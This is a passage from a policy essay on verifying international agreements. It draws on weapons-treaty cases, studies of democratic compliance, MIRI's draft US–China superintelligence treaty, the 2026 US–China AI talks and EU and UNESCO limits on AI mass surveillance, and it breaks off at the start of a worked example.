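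In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) then worked out what had happened without the missing hospital records. They began with a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had used to compensate families and checked it against gravestones and pathologists' notes. They asked relatives and friends where each patient had been in the first week of April. Of the 66 patients they could place on a map, 60 had been in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, with a military microbiology facility at its northern end. Sheep and cows had died of anthrax in villages farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

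Meselson and colleagues inferred the date from some army reservists who lived and worked outside the strip but had attended classes inside it, starting on Monday 2 April. Weather records from the city's airport showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day and hardly ever for the rest of the month. Bad meat would not have sickened people in a line downwind of a laboratory. The researchers counted 66 deaths and concluded that anthrax spores, perhaps less than a gram, had escaped from the laboratory that Monday.

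Much of their evidence had been in the city all along, in widows' memories and doctors' notes. Reporters could have gathered much of it within weeks if the state had let them. Once the Soviet press became freer, in 1990, newspapers began to print interviews with Sverdlovsk doctors who doubted the official story.

By then Western governments had a much better source in Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the whole network. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) reproduces internal documents that record how Soviet leaders reacted. In December officials decided to keep the meat story. In January the defence minister blocked a foreign ministry proposal to share a little information with the Americans. In May, after the British and American ambassadors protested, the Politburo member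 responsible for military industry sent Mikhail Gorbachev a misleading account of the programme, even though Gorbachev had been promoting *glasnost*, or openness, for several years.

President Boris Yeltsin admitted in January 1992 to "a lag in implementing" the convention and banned the work that April. Ken Alibek, another senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to the United States the same year. Leitenberg (1996), in *Biological Weapons Arms Control*, attributes the exposure essentially to the 1989 defector, not to the arms treaties of the period or even the Soviet collapse. Later defectors brought evidence that some of the work had continued after Yeltsin's ban. The military's part in the programme is still unclear. According to Zilinskas, its documents remain classified, and Russian officials under Vladimir Putin again deny that the programme broke the convention.

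As one would expect if the argument is right, thousands of people kept a very large violation secret for well over a decade, and the man who exposed it had to leave the country to do so.

The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, and Leitenberg points out that the Soviet government would not consider any on-site checks before the Stockholm agreement of 1986. The Soviet biological weapons programme may have stayed hidden because citizens could not speak or because foreigners had no right to look, and we can't tell which from this case alone.

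The first foreign visits suggest that inspections would have helped. British and American experts visited the laboratories in January 1991, while the Soviet government was still denying the weapons program, and left more suspicious. But Pasechnik had already told them what to look for. Biological weapons are also unusually hard to inspect for, because a plant that makes vaccines can also grow anthrax, and a government that can produce a weapon quickly doesn't need to keep a stockpile that inspectors could find.

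### Cases with inspectors

North Korea was even more closed than the Soviet Union, and inspectors found its violation within months. The government had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but didn't let the IAEA begin inspections until May 1992. According to *Presentations by David Albright*, it declared roughly 100 grams of separated plutonium and said it had processed spent fuel only once, in 1990, at its unfinished reprocessing plant. The inspectors sampled the plutonium and the leftover radioactive waste. Both carry a mix of isotopes that depends on the fuel's history, so plutonium and waste from one batch should match. Hans Blix, the agency's director, told the UN Security Council that they were "like two gloves which don't match", in a briefing published by the IAEA (1993). The mismatch meant that North Korea had to have more plutonium and more waste than it had shown the inspectors.

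The IAEA first noticed the discrepancies in July 1992, according to its *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). Satellite pictures supplied by another country then showed that a building with one visible storey had another below ground, apparently for nuclear waste. Neither finding required a defector or journalist. But North Korea refused to let inspectors take samples at the suspected waste sites, and it tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Neither better detection nor a free press would have solved that problem.

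In Iraq, by contrast, inspectors missed a large nuclear weapons programme. Before the 1991 Gulf War they mainly checked nuclear material that Iraq had declared, while Iraq secretly worked on a bomb, partly at sites near that material. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995) reports that the programme was discovered only after the war. Governments responded by drafting the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement under which a state declares much more and inspectors may visit more places.

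One of the states this stricter system exposed was a democracy, South Korea, whose protocol took effect in February 2004. That August the government declared that scientists at a state institute had used lasers to produce 200 milligrams of enriched uranium in 2000. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) adds that the government had twice refused to let the agency visit the laser centre. Inspectors had also found traces of plutonium in samples from a reactor site in Seoul in 1997. South Korea eventually attributed the traces to an experiment in 1982, when a general ruled the country. By 2000 the country had free elections and a lively press, but none of the 14 or so scientists in the laser project is known to have told a reporter. The government maintained that it had not known about the laser work. The amounts were tiny, so perhaps nobody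 involved thought there was anything to expose.

Both people and instruments contributed to verification in Iran. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, revealed secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak at a press conference in Washington. Al Bawaba's *Opposition group* (2002) reported that the group cited sources inside the Iranian government. The disclosure led to one of the most intensive inspections in the IAEA's history, according to Gerami and Goldschmidt (2012). This appears to be a success for citizen reporting, though it relied on the press in another country.

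*NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006), by the analyst Jeffrey Lewis on Arms Control Wonk, argues instead that American intelligence knew about the sites before the exiles did. It had been watching the sites for about a year, using satellite pictures and records of Iranian purchases, and had recruited a member of the smuggling network that supplied Iran. It gave the IAEA the coordinates before the exiles spoke. Lewis believes someone then leaked the finding to them. They described Natanz as a plant for making fuel, but Iran was building it to enrich uranium. This error fits his view that their information was second-hand.

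The treaty on intermediate-range missiles that put American inspectors at Votkinsk is the best evidence that a closed state will accept intrusive checks and keep its word. Over thirteen years the United States carried out 851 inspections, and the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles, according to the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001). But inspectors did not find the 72 SS-23 missiles that the Soviet Union had given to Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and East Germany in 1985, two years before the treaty banned that type. Associated Press (1990) reported that Washington asked Moscow about the missiles only after an East German news report, months after the communist government there had fallen. Whether the transfer was a violation is debatable, because it came before the treaty. In the speech *The SS-23 Issue*, Hyde (1990), a Republican congressman, still treated the late discovery as a warning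 about verification. Inspections ended in 2001, and by 2013 at the latest the United States was complaining that Russia had broken the treaty.

Democracies can also punish people who reveal nuclear secrets, as Israel did with Mordechai Vanunu. Vanunu, a technician at the Dimona nuclear plant, gave photographs and a detailed account of its weapons work to a London newspaper in 1986. Israeli agents lured him to Rome and abducted him, and an Israeli court sentenced him to 18 years in prison. Israel had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so he did not expose a violation of it. But he did what Rotblat wanted citizens to do, and Rotblat lists his sentence alongside Sakharov's exile. Like Pasechnik, Vanunu spoke only after he had left the country.

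| Case | State | What instruments or inspectors detected | What people disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | Closed | Little, with no inspections before 1991 | Defectors described the programme |
| North Korea's plutonium, 1992 | Closed | Samples and satellite pictures exposed a false declaration | Nothing known |
| Iran's Natanz site, 2002 | Largely closed | Satellite pictures and purchase records | An exile group and a source in the smuggling network |
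| Soviet missiles after 1987 | Closed, then opening | Inspectors confirmed the destruction of declared missiles | East German media reported missiles held by an ally |
| South Korea's experiments, declared in 2004 | Open by 2000 | Samples raised suspicion, and new duties led to a declaration | Nothing known before the declaration |
| Israel's weapons, 1986 | Open | No full inspections | Vanunu gave evidence to a newspaper |

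### Reading so few cases

Verification does not always need a free press or whistleblowers, since inspectors caught North Korea without any help from its citizens. But where inspectors had no access, or saw only what a government had declared, closed states hid large programmes for years, and it sometimes took an insider or a newly free press to reveal what the inspectors had missed. Instruments worked best for plutonium, which leaves physical traces that are hard to fake. Human sources mattered most for biological weapons, because the equipment can pass for civilian equipment.

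The open states did not behave as the argument requires. South Korean scientists kept quiet about a small violation, and Israel punished Vanunu for revealing a large secret. But openness may still make a difference. A newspaper published Vanunu's photographs within months of his leaving Israel, and no comparable leak from North Korea is known. A South Korean project with thousands of staff would also have been much harder to hide than one with 14.

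The bigger problem is that the table includes only cases that somebody discovered. It leaves out any closed state that cheated successfully, so it can't show how often cheating succeeds. It also can't show how many open states were tempted to cheat but held back because they expected a leak, and this deterrence may be the most valuable thing a free press provides. The cases also differ in too many other ways, including the weapon, the decade and the inspectors' powers, to isolate the effect of the form of government.

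### Do democracies keep treaties better?

Statistical studies can cover many more countries, though mostly in areas where cheating is less dangerous. The usual theory is that voters, courts and opposition parties can punish elected leaders for breaking a promise. Neumayer (2002), in *Do Democracies Exhibit Stronger International Environmental Commitment?*, found strong evidence that democracies ratify more environmental agreements and are better at filing the reports required by the treaty on trade in endangered species. However, filing reports is much less demanding than giving up a weapon.

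Elections can also push leaders to break agreements. Voters may want protection from foreign competition, for example, even when a trade agreement forbids it. Democracies vary widely in how well they follow world trade rules, and Rickard's *Democratic Differences* traces some of this variation to their electoral systems. When researchers separate autocracies by type, most types comply about as well as democracies. The exception is regimes in which one leader dominates a ruling party, which are quicker than democracies to sign agreements and worse at keeping them. Whether China under Xi Jinping belongs in that group is a matter of judgment, but he has moved it in that direction.

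Like the studies of EU and OECD membership, this research has a selection problem, because governments tend to join treaties they already mean to follow. A good record of compliance may therefore reflect that choice more than the treaty's effect. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, tested this on an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting certain currency payments. Earlier work had found that governments that accepted the rule mostly obeyed it. After she accounted for their reasons for accepting it, including ones researchers can't observe directly, the commitment itself had little effect.

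The problem is worse when researchers compare democracies with autocracies, because the two seem to differ in which treaties they join. Böhmelt and Butkutė (2017), in *The Self-Selection of Democracies into Treaty Design*, argue that democratic leaders are wary of legally demanding environmental treaties because they expect political consequences at home if they fail to comply. Fuhrmann and Berejikian (2012) found that democracies trying to get nuclear weapons were more likely to stay outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty than to join it and cheat. India and Israel, for instance, never signed the treaty, so they have no record of violating it.

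A democracy's signature on an AI agreement may therefore be somewhat more reliable than an autocracy's, but also harder to get. The US Senate might refuse to ratify a strict agreement that Beijing had signed with little intention of keeping it. Admitting only democracies to the agency would not make Senate ratification easier, and it would avoid an insincere Chinese commitment only by leaving China unsupervised.

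The evidence is also thin, despite decades of argument. Schmid's conference abstract *Regime Type and State Compliance in International Cooperation* states that nobody has yet systematically studied whether autocracies are less likely to comply. That slightly understates the work discussed above, but none of it comes close to settling how a government would behave under an AI treaty.

### Getting information out of a closed member

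An AI agency could try to get some of the benefits of an open society without requiring one. Rotblat's reporting clause would be a technical condition if it covered only AI. Each member would have to exempt reports to the agency from its secrecy laws and promise not to punish the people who made them. China might refuse, and if it agreed, a Chinese engineer would have good reason not to trust the promise. But the clause would also apply to American companies, and Vanunu's case suggests that democracies need it.

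Asylum would probably do more, because it does not depend on the good faith of the government under suspicion. Other members could promise in advance to take in anyone who brought credible evidence of a violation, along with their family, as Clark and Sohn proposed. Inspectors could also have the right to interview engineers in private, and abroad if the engineers preferred. They should also consider anonymous reports, which could not prove a violation but could help them decide where to look, as Pasechnik's information did.

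How much the agency would need whistleblowers depends on what it was trying to detect. Like plutonium production, a very large training run takes a lot of specialised equipment and electricity, which inspectors can physically check. A small team working on a more efficient way to train models is closer to a Biopreparat laboratory. The team's computers would look like anyone else's, and the agency might never hear about the work unless a team member reported it.

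## A draft US–China treaty on superintelligence: technical conditions only

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, has drafted an agreement that includes physical checks on data centres and protection for whistleblowers, but no test of how members govern themselves. MIRI's researchers think superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, would probably kill everyone if companies built it with present methods. They want the United States and China to stop its development together, perhaps for decades. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out the agreement's fifteen articles, with a commentary on each, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, and presented a shorter version at a conference in 2026.

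### What a party must accept

The main limits use a measure of computing work called the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one arithmetical step on a chip. Models generally become more capable as developers spend more of these steps on training them. The draft has three thresholds:

- Above 10²² FLOP, a training run needs approval and monitoring.
- Above 10²³ FLOP, further training of an existing model is illegal.
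- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, any training run is illegal.

These limits are low enough that they would have prohibited DeepSeek from training its V3 model in 2024, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) cites an estimate that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025. Companies could keep running models they had already trained, but they could not train new ones on the same scale.

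Scher and colleagues chose a low ceiling because algorithms keep improving. They cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take only 10²⁴ in two years. Parties would therefore have to stop research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or allows it to be trained with much less computation, along with work on faster AI chips. The ban also covers funding, teaching and publishing the most dangerous research. Narrow applications such as medical diagnosis would remain legal.

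Each party would have 120 days to register every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s and move it into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The 16-chip cutoff follows from the training limits. At half their top speed, which is a realistic rate, 16 of these chips perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. A training run on them would reach the monitoring threshold in about a week and the ceiling in two years. Parties would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Monitors would also track each new AI chip from the factory to the data centre.

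A training run above the monitoring threshold could begin only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site had both approved it in writing. This rule would apply in every member country, so a laboratory in Norway would need both Chinese and American approval.

Any party could also ask for a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. An Executive Council, initially consisting of the United States and China, would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so either country could veto an inspection on its own territory. The Stockholm rules of 1986 allowed only three inspections a year but gave no state such a veto.

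MIRI's earlier version had no such veto. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would have let a council of 15 states order inspections by majority vote and given every party a vote in an annual conference. In the later draft, Scher and colleagues gave control to the two leading AI powers because no agreement could work without them, and because a small council can change the rules quickly. This probably makes the draft more acceptable to Washington and Beijing, but it also makes the inspection rules weakest for the two countries that matter most. Their intelligence services would have to detect what inspections missed, though each government could at least treat a veto by the other as a sign that something might be wrong.

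### Joining and staying out

The draft has no article on how a state joins, and none of its fifteen articles mentions elections, courts or human rights as a condition. Scher and colleagues expect the coalition to expand "to include as many countries as possible over time". MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the members to former rivals or enemies who joined forces against an urgent threat. Britain and the United States fought beside Stalin's Soviet Union on that basis.

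Much of the text is about states that stay out, which could not own or operate AI chips that might help produce superintelligence. Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the machines that make them. A member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and then hand over or destroy its large chip clusters. If there were credible evidence that any state was trying to build superintelligence, a party could take "Protective Actions". These could include cyberattacks or military strikes on the facilities, normally only after sanctions and diplomacy had failed.

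A political criterion would make little sense in this agreement. MIRI's coalition would want every state with a serious computing industry to join as soon as possible, whereas the EU can leave a candidate waiting for decades. The coalition could hardly reject a government over how its police behave and then deny it chips for not being a member.

Membership would be universal but unequal. The Executive Council would review each Protective Action afterwards, but because it decides by consensus, China or the United States could block a finding against itself. The text forbids annexation and permanent occupation, but a smaller state would have to trust two powerful governments to respect those limits. Taiwan has the most reason to worry, and Scher and colleagues suggest that it declare itself bound by the agreement and admit inspectors without becoming a party, much as it does with the IAEA.

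### What each check needs from a society

The draft treaty has no political criterion, but its checks may not work equally well in every country. Some require nothing from the country being inspected, while others depend on whether its people can speak freely.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it needs from the country |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite pictures, electricity use, records of chip sales | Large data centres and missing chips | Very little, since other countries can collect much of the evidence |
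| Inspectors, cameras, devices attached to chips | Whether declared chips are training a model or only running one | Access to the buildings |
| Interviews with researchers | Whether anyone is doing banned research | Permission to meet them, and their freedom to answer honestly |
| Whistleblower programmes | Undeclared chips and secret projects | People who dare to report, and protection for them afterwards |

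Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, sort the available methods differently, into six layers. One layer uses security features built into the chips, and two use external devices that engineers could fit to existing chips. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence, which depend on the people involved in AI, although intelligence services also use satellites. A government would want several layers because it has to check both that known data centres are keeping to the rules and that no hidden ones exist, and a device attached to a chip helps only after inspectors have found the chip.

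Baker and colleagues suggest that the methods based on people could be available soonest because they need no new technology. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, likewise rate interviews and whistleblower programmes as highly feasible within a year. They estimate one to four years to develop a system in which an AI examines secret data and reveals only its conclusion. These estimates are reasonable as engineering but leave out politics. An agency could set up a confidential reporting line in weeks, but an engineer in Hangzhou might not trust it for years.

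The same problem affects interviews. Scher and Thiergart recommend holding them in neutral places and guaranteeing the researchers' safety. Article IX of the MIRI draft, however, lets a researcher's home state oversee the interview "to ensure no misconduct". This concession is understandable, since neither government would want the other's officials alone with its best engineers. But it would remove most of the value of interviewing a Chinese researcher, who would be very unlikely to reveal a secret project in front of a Chinese official. An American researcher might also be guarded in front of an FBI agent, but would have less to fear.

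How much this weakens the agreement depends on the violation. The United States would not need a Chinese informant to find the largest data centres. Inspectors could then check what the chips were doing, although Scher and colleagues think they would have to do this in person until reliable remote monitoring is available, probably in two to five years. Banned research by a small team is much harder to detect. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough for inspectors to interview a large share, but the interviews would help only if the researchers answered truthfully.

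Progress in AI has made this harder since MIRI wrote the draft. Scher and colleagues designed it for models that could not yet do much AI research, and warned that controls on the use of more capable models would have to be more invasive. Models already do part of the research at leading AI companies. An agreement signed now would therefore need some way to check what existing models were being used for, as well as whether anyone was training new ones.

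### A whistleblower in Shanghai or San Francisco

Article X contains the draft's strongest protection for individuals. Parties must not dismiss, prosecute, imprison or block the travel of anyone who reports a violation in good faith to the coalition or to another party. Contracts that forbid such reports would be void. People could report anonymously, which Rotblat would not have allowed. Members would offer asylum to those who report and to their families.

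China would have to change its law a great deal. Chinese authorities reward people who report unsafe products or corrupt officials to them, but under Article 111 of the Criminal Law, giving state secrets or intelligence to a foreign organisation normally carries five to ten years in prison, and life in especially serious cases. A 2023 revision of the counter-espionage law extended it to documents and data that bear on national security and interests. Information about an undeclared data centre would almost certainly qualify.

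Even warning people inside China can be risky. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for telling colleagues about a new illness, later identified as Covid-19. The authorities withdrew the reprimand only after he had died of it. An AI engineer might also be unable to reach a country that offered asylum. The Information, a technology news site, reported in 2025 that DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports.

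The MIRI draft contains a narrow human-rights duty that forbids governments from punishing a person for revealing a violation of the agreement. The duty applies to members and is not a condition for joining. The Chinese government would find it easier to accept than general freedom of speech, but its negotiators would probably still resist this clause more than any limit on FLOP, because it would allow some citizens to give the government's secrets to the United States.

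American whistleblowers have better protection, but it has large gaps. A California law in force since January 2026 protects certain safety employees of frontier developers who report a catastrophic risk to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to managers who can investigate it. The law does not cover reports to an international agency. A bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025 would protect AI employees nationwide. If the work were classified, an employee who went to the press could face prison. Reality Winner, a contractor for the National Security Agency, was sentenced in 2018 to more than five years in prison for sending one classified report to a news website.

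A dispute at OpenAI shows that an employee's position can be uncertain even without secret government work. In October 2026 the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. The three reject that account and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and said that talking to METR was part of the job.

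Outsiders can't yet tell who is right. But the three researchers could make their case in a public letter, the press could print it, and there is no sign that anyone faced arrest. In China, people with a similar complaint would have had far less chance of reaching the public. The MIRI draft might not have saved the researchers' jobs, because Article X protects reports to the coalition or a party, and METR is neither. If drafters want outside evaluators to provide early warning, they should extend the protection to people who talk to those evaluators.

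### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

MIRI does not expect the two governments to adopt the whole draft at once. In its *Summary*, the governments first jointly promise not to use AI for certain purposes, such as attacks on critical infrastructure, and start tracking their own chips. They then set up secure channels between senior officials and notify each other of major training runs. Later, they negotiate limits that each side can verify.

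The actual talks began in September, during a trade negotiation. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) noted that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time.

Days later, Xi visited Washington for a three-day summit. On 26 September, both governments announced a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The White House told reporters that they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

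Progress after that was slow, at least in public. On 10 November Secretary of State Marco Rubio described the talks as technical and said there was nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). A week later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said each side should be able to warn the other promptly about a serious incident involving its models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

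At their next summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but had not gone into a specific definition, whereas the MIRI draft defines it as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Four days after the summit, participants in Brookings' online discussion *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) were still asking how the two countries would take the dialogue and the incident channel forward.

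The incident channel looks like one of MIRI's early steps, but without the exchange of information about training runs and data centres. It also depends on each government's willingness to admit an accident. In 1979, the Soviet Union had the means to report the Sverdlovsk anthrax accident but blamed the deaths on bad meat.

ABC News's list of results from the September summit ranges from tariffs and coal to Iran and the chemicals used to make fentanyl, but does not include human rights. BigGo Finance's account of the Shenzhen summit does not mention them either. American officials may have raised the subject in private, but they evidently did not make it a condition for progress on AI. Rubio was involved even though, as a senator, he sponsored the law against imports made with forced labour in Xinjiang.

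### Repression under a technical agreement

An agreement like MIRI's could leave China's surveillance unchanged. For example, an inspector visiting a police data centre in Xinjiang would check whether the chips were training a prohibited model. If they were only matching faces against a database, the inspector would record that China was complying. Chinese officials could then point out that foreign experts had examined the site and found no violation.

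The agreement could also give governments new power over researchers. Each party would need an agency to keep in touch with researchers in sensitive fields and punish those who broke the ban, and international monitors might track where such researchers worked. In a country without independent courts, officials could use the ban against a scientist whose politics they disliked.

The research ban would raise a different problem in the United States, where the Constitution protects publishing. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the question remains unsettled. Beijing could ban the publication of AI research far more easily than Washington could, so even purely technical conditions may fit an authoritarian system better.

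Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the monitoring of chips and the tracking of researchers, but argue that the present course is far more dangerous for freedom. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its makers, they argue, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history, with little to stop them from ruling permanently. A halt would give societies time to prepare for that risk. Scher and colleagues also note that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts nuclear research. To limit the abuse of new powers, they suggest narrow legal authority, multilateral control and transparency.

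This is a good reply to someone who fears a future dictatorship built on AI, but it offers little to people whom the Chinese police are watching now. The proposed safeguards are also weakest where abuse is most likely, since a Chinese researcher can't sue the state for exceeding its authority under a treaty. MIRI's researchers would presumably answer that an agreement to prevent human extinction should not wait for reforms that Beijing has refused for decades. If they are right about the danger, their answer is very strong. Someone who thinks the danger is remote has more reason to hold out for concessions on rights. Experts disagree widely about how great the danger is. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to surpass people at everything.

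Under the draft, members could still press China about repression by criticising it, imposing sanctions over Xinjiang or refusing to sell it chips. The coalition would approve most chip sales between members but would not require anyone to sell. Beijing might well demand an end to such measures as a condition of signing. Yet according to BigGo Finance, Washington tightened its limits on advanced chip exports just before the Shenzhen summit, and Xi still agreed to the guardrails. That is modest evidence that China will discuss AI safety while under pressure on other subjects, though it has not yet had to admit inspectors.

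## Bans on AI mass surveillance: can a limit be defined and checked?

Police in Xinjiang could use facial recognition without violating MIRI's draft. To protect the people being watched, drafters would have to add a limit on surveillance, either as a human-rights criterion for joining or as a duty of members. The wording would have to make clear which systems break the limit, and outsiders would need a way to find those systems. UNESCO has tried to write such a limit in one sentence, and the EU in several pages.

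### UNESCO's sentence

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) states in paragraph 26 that "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". The paragraph defines neither term, though social scoring usually means rating people on their behaviour and treating them better or worse as a result. Governments apply the whole Recommendation "on a voluntary basis".

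All 193 member states adopted the Recommendation by acclamation in November 2021. IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) pointed out that these states included countries known to carry out this kind of surveillance. Gabriela Ramos, who spoke for UNESCO on the text, called such technologies invasive but named no country, according to the South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm*. China could easily approve the sentence because, with mass surveillance undefined, it could describe its own systems as ordinary policing or counterterrorism.

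UNESCO's *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021) records that the United States, which had left UNESCO, only observed the negotiations. The country rejoined in 2023 but is due to leave again at the end of December 2026.

### The EU's ban on live identification

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act of 2024, a binding law, bans practices including some kinds of social scoring and the building of face databases by scraping pictures from the internet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban closest to mass surveillance applies only when four conditions hold together: the system identifies people at a distance by comparing their faces or other physical traits with a database, it does so in real time, it does so in a place open to the public, and it is used for law enforcement.

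Even then, the police may use such a system where it is "strictly necessary" to:

- search for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- prevent a specific and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- find or identify a person suspected of a listed crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years.

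The listed crimes range from terrorism and murder to drug trafficking and environmental crime. A country that wants to use an exception must first pass its own law. The police must then assess the effect on people's rights, register the system, and get approval for each use from a court or an independent administrative authority. In an emergency, they may start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. They may not arrest someone based only on a match.

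These are serious safeguards, but they control when live identification is used, not how many people it scans. To find one suspected murderer in a railway station, the software has to scan everybody there. *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024), an article on the German legal site Verfassungsblog, argues that the Act still allows broad use of live identification. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, complains in *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* that the law falls far short of the full ban EDRi wanted.

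The Act has two further gaps that matter for an international agreement. Like the Council of Europe's convention, it leaves out national security. And according to *Prohibited practices*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the ban on live identification covers only the use of a system, whereas other bans also cover its sale. A European company may therefore build and sell abroad a system that European police could not lawfully use.

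### Amendments and enforcement

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. In May 2026, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) found that most of the member states it consulted saw no need to change the list, mainly because they had little experience of using it. Two months later, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two bans anyway, one on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent and one on systems that make child abuse material. Both took effect on 2 December. The regulation left the ban on live identification unchanged but postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, including those on police searches of recorded footage, until December 2027.

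A year after the bans began to apply, no authority had announced any action to enforce them, according to an earlier post in the Future of Privacy Forum's series. According to the post, authorities could enforce the bans from August 2025, when the Act's provisions on fines took effect, but the Commission gives the date as August 2026, when the rules on supervision took effect. Governments have also been slow to appoint supervisors, which they were supposed to do by August 2025. In March 2026, the Commission's list had a national contact point for only eight of the 27 countries (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). A company that breaks a ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But each country decides whether to fine its own public bodies, so a police force may face no fine.

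An early test came in March 2025, when Hungary's parliament allowed the Budapest Pride march to be banned and let the police use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Joining a banned march is not on the Act's list of serious crimes, so scanning the crowd live would almost certainly have broken the Act's ban on live facial recognition, but matching photographs the next day might not have. Campaigners asked the Commission to intervene, and tens of thousands of people marched in June regardless.

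Older privacy law has achieved more, at least in Austria. The police photographed a man at a climate protest in Vienna in 2023 and compared his picture with a database of more than 600,000 faces. They opened a criminal investigation and later dropped it. He learned of the search only by asking what data they held on him. In 2026 epicenter.works, the group that brought his complaint, announced in *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition* that the regulator had found the search unlawful because the police had relied on a general provision written for fingerprint records. The police had been making such searches since 2020. The group also describes an Austrian who spent two months in prison after the software wrongly identified him as the leader of a criminal organisation.

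### Four ways to draw the line

UNESCO's sentence mainly limits surveillance by purpose. This addresses what people object to, which is a government using AI to watch its critics or a minority. But officials choose how to describe their purpose, and they will rarely call it repression. They can also buy a system to look for lost children and later use it to watch demonstrators without changing any equipment.

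A ban on a specific technique, such as live facial recognition, is easier to apply because an engineer can tell whether a system uses it. The EU relies mostly on this approach. But such a ban doesn't cover other ways to get the same result. The Austrian police, for example, used a still photograph. A government can also follow people through their phones, number plates or bank cards, or have a language model read their messages. Drafters would need to keep adding techniques to the ban as developers invented them.

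Surveillance is "mass" because of its scale, so drafters might define it by a number, such as 100,000 people a year. That threshold would cover automatic passport gates at any large airport but not a system that tracked every adult in a Uyghur village of 800 people. A government could also divide one national system into many local ones that each stayed below the threshold. Drafters could cover the village by measuring the share of a community under surveillance, but they would then have to define a community.

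The remaining option is to allow surveillance only with legal safeguards, such as a court order. Many democracies already regulate home searches this way. But a court order does not guarantee narrow surveillance, since a secret American court repeatedly approved the National Security Agency's bulk collection of phone records. In a country where judges obey the ruling party, requiring a court order would do little to limit surveillance.

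Each approach fails in a different way, which is a reason to combine them. The EU does this by restricting the technique, limiting the purposes it can be used for and requiring court approval, but the resulting rule is long and complex.

### A two-sentence clause

Suppose that drafters wanted something short enough for the charter of an AI agency. They might write:

> Members shall not use AI to identify, track or rate people in bulk, except to find missing people or suspects in serious crimes whom an independent court has named in advance. They shall delete the data of everyone else within a day and publish each year how many people each system scanned.

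Three systems show how it would work.

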